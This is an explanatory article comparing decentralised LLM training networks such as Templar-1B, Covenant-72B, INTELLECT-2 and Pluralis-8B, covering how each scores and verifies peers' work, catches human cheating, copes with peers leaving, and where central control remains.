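Several groups have trained language models over the internet on strangers' machines. The peers in these networks mostly contribute computing power rather than private data. They train on public text, so an organiser can test a peer's update on the same text or repeat part of the work, which would not be possible with a clinic's private X-rays. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) says federated learning has a fundamentally different goal from these networks.

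The early networks relied on volunteers. Hivemind, a project for training large models on thousands of volunteers' computers, pays nothing and lets anyone keep the trained model, so a volunteer has little to gain by faking work. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes sahajBERT, a Bengali language model that volunteers trained. Four members of the team still had to manage the run, answer participants' questions and investigate errors.

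Some later networks pay peers in cryptocurrency, which gives people a reason to fake work.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a scoring system called Gauntlet. They used it to train Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token. Anyone could register, with any hardware. Participants called validators, who must put tokens at risk as a stake, score the other peers. A round works like this:

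1. The system assigns each peer its own batch of public text. The peer trains on it and uploads an update to cloud storage before a deadline.
2. The validator runs quick checks on many peers. The update must arrive on time and in the right format. The validator also compares a few of the peer's parameters with its own. Each round moves every parameter by the same small step, up or down, so the difference shows roughly how many rounds the peer is out of step. A peer more than three rounds out fails.
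3. The validator tests five random peers more thoroughly. It applies a small part of each update to the model and measures how far the model's error falls on random text.
4. It ranks the five and adjusts their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players of games. The raw improvements vary too much between rounds to compare directly.
5. It repeats the test on each peer's assigned text. If the update helps more there than on random text, the peer's training record μ moves towards 1. If it helps less, μ moves towards −1.
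6. The peer's score is μ times its rating. The validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's, squares the results and divides the payment in proportion.
7. The updates of the 15 highest-scoring peers count equally in the average, and the rest don't count at all.

Step 5 is there to catch copying. A copied update can earn as high a rating as the original. But the original peer trained on different text, so the copy should help no more on the copier's assigned text than on random text. Suppose an honest peer's update does better on its assigned text in 80 per cent of tests:

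| | Honest peer | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| Tests won on assigned text | 80% | 50% |
| Average μ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rating | 25 | 25 |
| Score | 15 | 0 |

This solves the problem of copied updates, which OpenCLAW-Nexus's benchmark test accepts, but it may not stop one party from using several names. A party with two names could train a single update on both assigned batches and submit it twice. The update should help more on each batch than on random text, so both names would pass. The published algorithm never compares updates with one another, but no experiment has tested this attack.

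Lidin and colleagues square the scores to encourage a party with ten processors to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones. This works only if extra computing raises a score enough. If merging two equal peers multiplies their score (measured from the lowest score) by k, the merged peer earns about k² times what one of them did, while two separate peers together earn twice what one did. Merging therefore earns more only if k is above about 1.41. A party using the double submission would get the stronger score under both names anyway.

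Gauntlet counts a missing update as a failed quick check, whatever the cause. Each failure multiplies the peer's record, μ, by 0.75, so missing three checked rounds cuts it to 42 per cent of its earlier value.

The ten clinics couldn't use this method. To run step 5 on B's update, A would need B's X-rays. The validator also needs every peer to hold the same model, which is impossible on the ring. An earlier version of Gauntlet let models drift apart, and the team struggled to tell whether a difference in error came from the update or the drift.

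### What happened in the two Gauntlet runs

Templar-1B trained for 20,000 rounds. On three standard tests, it scored within half a point of a model that Lidin and colleagues trained centrally. Its error fell faster than the central model's in the first half of training. They infer that the payments encouraged peers to process more data or tune their training. They couldn't measure how much data each peer used, but estimate the total at between 100 and 200 billion tokens (pieces of words), compared with 120 billion for the central model. The similar scores therefore don't show that the network learned as efficiently as the central model.

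The team also simulated three peers: a standard one, one that processed twice as much data, and one that had fallen three rounds behind. The ratings soon separated them, but none of the three was copying or posing as several peers. The live run shows that an open network can train a useful model with Gauntlet. Lidin and colleagues report that giving all updates the same size greatly reduced the influence of bad peers in that run, but they publish no figures on copiers, duplicate identities, idle peers or turnover, so the run doesn't show how often anyone tried to cheat.

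The same group later trained a much larger model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join, but the team expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 datacentre processors. The model did slightly better than Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B on some tests and worse on others.

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The system accepted at most 20 updates per round and also rejected poor or suspicious ones, so it discarded about three in ten. The team doesn't break these down by reason, so we can't tell how many came from cheats and how many from honest peers. Some of the waste was deliberate, because the team set the rewards to attract slightly more peers than it needed, so that a spare could quickly replace any that left.

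At least 70 different peer identities contributed during the run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners without the researchers noticing. However, one owner can hold several identities, so the number of participants could be lower than 70.

Participants in the earlier Bittensor network hoarded their models. Its operators have since designed *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, in which peers work on the same model and validators pay each peer in proportion to its measured work.

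### Checking answers instead of training

In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), the company Prime Intellect opened a different part of the work to outside peers, who generated answers to maths and programming problems. A trusted cluster used the answers to improve a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the ones that earn rewards. The peers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the cluster.

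Validators checked the peers' work for several kinds of cheating:

- To catch a peer that uses the wrong model, they require a fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. A validator recomputes the values and compares them.
- To catch a peer that writes answers with a smaller, cheaper model, they check how likely the large model was to choose each token.
- To catch a peer that cuts answers short, they require an answer to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10 per cent.
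- To stop peers from picking easy problems, a formula chooses the problems from the peer's address, the training step and the number of answers it has already submitted.

Checking an answer is up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator already has the whole answer and doesn't need to produce it token by token. Validators can also check a random sample. A peer that submits a bad file loses part of its stake and has to leave.

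These checks are stronger than a reputation score because they come close to repeating the work. They suit answers to public problems but not training on private data.

### How often peers came and went

The most detailed record of turnover comes from Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that Pluralis Research trained over 40 days in May and June 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided the model into seven stages and assigned each machine one stage. Contributors needed a suitable graphics card and a fast connection, and the company admitted about 60 machines at a time.

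| Participation in Pluralis-8B | Number |
|---|---|
| Contributors' machines over the whole run | 330 |
| People or groups operating them | 176 |
| Times a machine joined | 669 |
| Times a machine left | 607 |
| Internet addresses that asked to join | 612 |
| Internet addresses admitted at least once | 208 |

Operators ran nearly two machines each on average, so it was normal for one party to have several identities, and this was not a sign of an attack. The 612 addresses sent 3.3 million requests to join, mostly because their software kept retrying while the run was full. With about 61 machines online at a time for five weeks, the average stay was a little over three days.

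A machine that joined had an outdated copy of its stage. For 400 training steps, it received averages from the other machines, but its own parameters didn't count towards them. For the next 100 steps, it trained but still had no influence on the average. At about 50 seconds a step, catching up took seven hours, or roughly a tenth of an average stay. Avraham and colleagues saw no notable jumps in error as machines finished catching up. This fits the simulations in which returning peers did best by dropping their own stale models, and the clinics could do the same.

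A machine that failed to complete two of any three consecutive averaging rounds shut itself down. The rule followed tests on a smaller model, where learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 per cent of machines completed each round. As in Gauntlet, the reason for the failure made no difference, but a machine that had shut down could rejoin and catch up.

Departures did more harm when many contributors left at once. When a large group left Pluralis-8B at about step 40,000, the error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model with 10 billion parameters, was trained over 42 days on a network that grew from 4 to 14 nodes. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), the team went back to a saved copy after 4 of its 12 nodes disappeared at once. Pluralis probably coped better because it kept four machines of its own in each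 stage that contributors could join.

Psyche, a network from the company Nous Research, lets peers join or leave only at the start or end of an epoch (a group of training steps), according to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*. If too few peers remain, training pauses and the network saves the model. Some peers act as witnesses and record which results have arrived, using a compact list called a Bloom filter. This can reveal that a peer sent nothing, but not whether a result is any good.

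These runs show that training can survive constant turnover. They used public text, so when a machine left, another could process the same data. A clinic with unique data would be harder to replace.

### Who stayed in charge

Open entry didn't remove central control from any of these runs:

| Run | Who could join | What the organisers or a leading validator controlled |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | Admission |
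| Templar-1B | Anyone | The list of accepted updates and the saved models |
| INTELLECT-2 | Anyone with suitable hardware | Training, checking and coordination |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone who could supply the computing power | The choice of updates |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone with suitable hardware, if there was room | Admission, averaging, and the first and last stages |

Psyche is harder to classify because Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents it as a network anyone can join, while the Covenant-72B paper lists Psyche's 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, as the work of approved participants. The network may be designed for open participation even if that training run was restricted.

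Pluralis had the most visible control. Its admission service issued short-lived credentials, so the company could expel a machine by not renewing them. The service also checked that contributors ran unmodified software, which was the main protection against corrupted updates. Avraham and colleagues publish no count of cheating machines. Only company machines computed the averages, and the first and last stages alone provided 30 per cent of the computing capacity. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

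Dividing the model into stages can deter free-riding. Contributors could join only the middle five of the seven stages, so they couldn't leave with a complete model. Pluralis could have assembled one, because it had machines in every stage and saved copies of their parameters, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full model.

In Templar-1B, the validator with the largest stake supplied the saved models and the list of 15 peers whose updates counted. A peer that used a different list would have fallen out of sync with the others and lost its score. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed almost two years of data from all of Bittensor's active projects and found that stake strongly predicted earnings, while good performance brought only weak rewards. The analysis doesn't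 assess Gauntlet separately, and Gauntlet may have rewarded performance better.

Bittensor's founders may have had more power than any validator. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left the network. The company's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network and suspending payments to the company's projects (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Steeves replied that he cannot suspend such payments (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026). The two men had co-authored the Gauntlet paper a year earlier. Whoever is right, three people held the keys for approving network upgrades.
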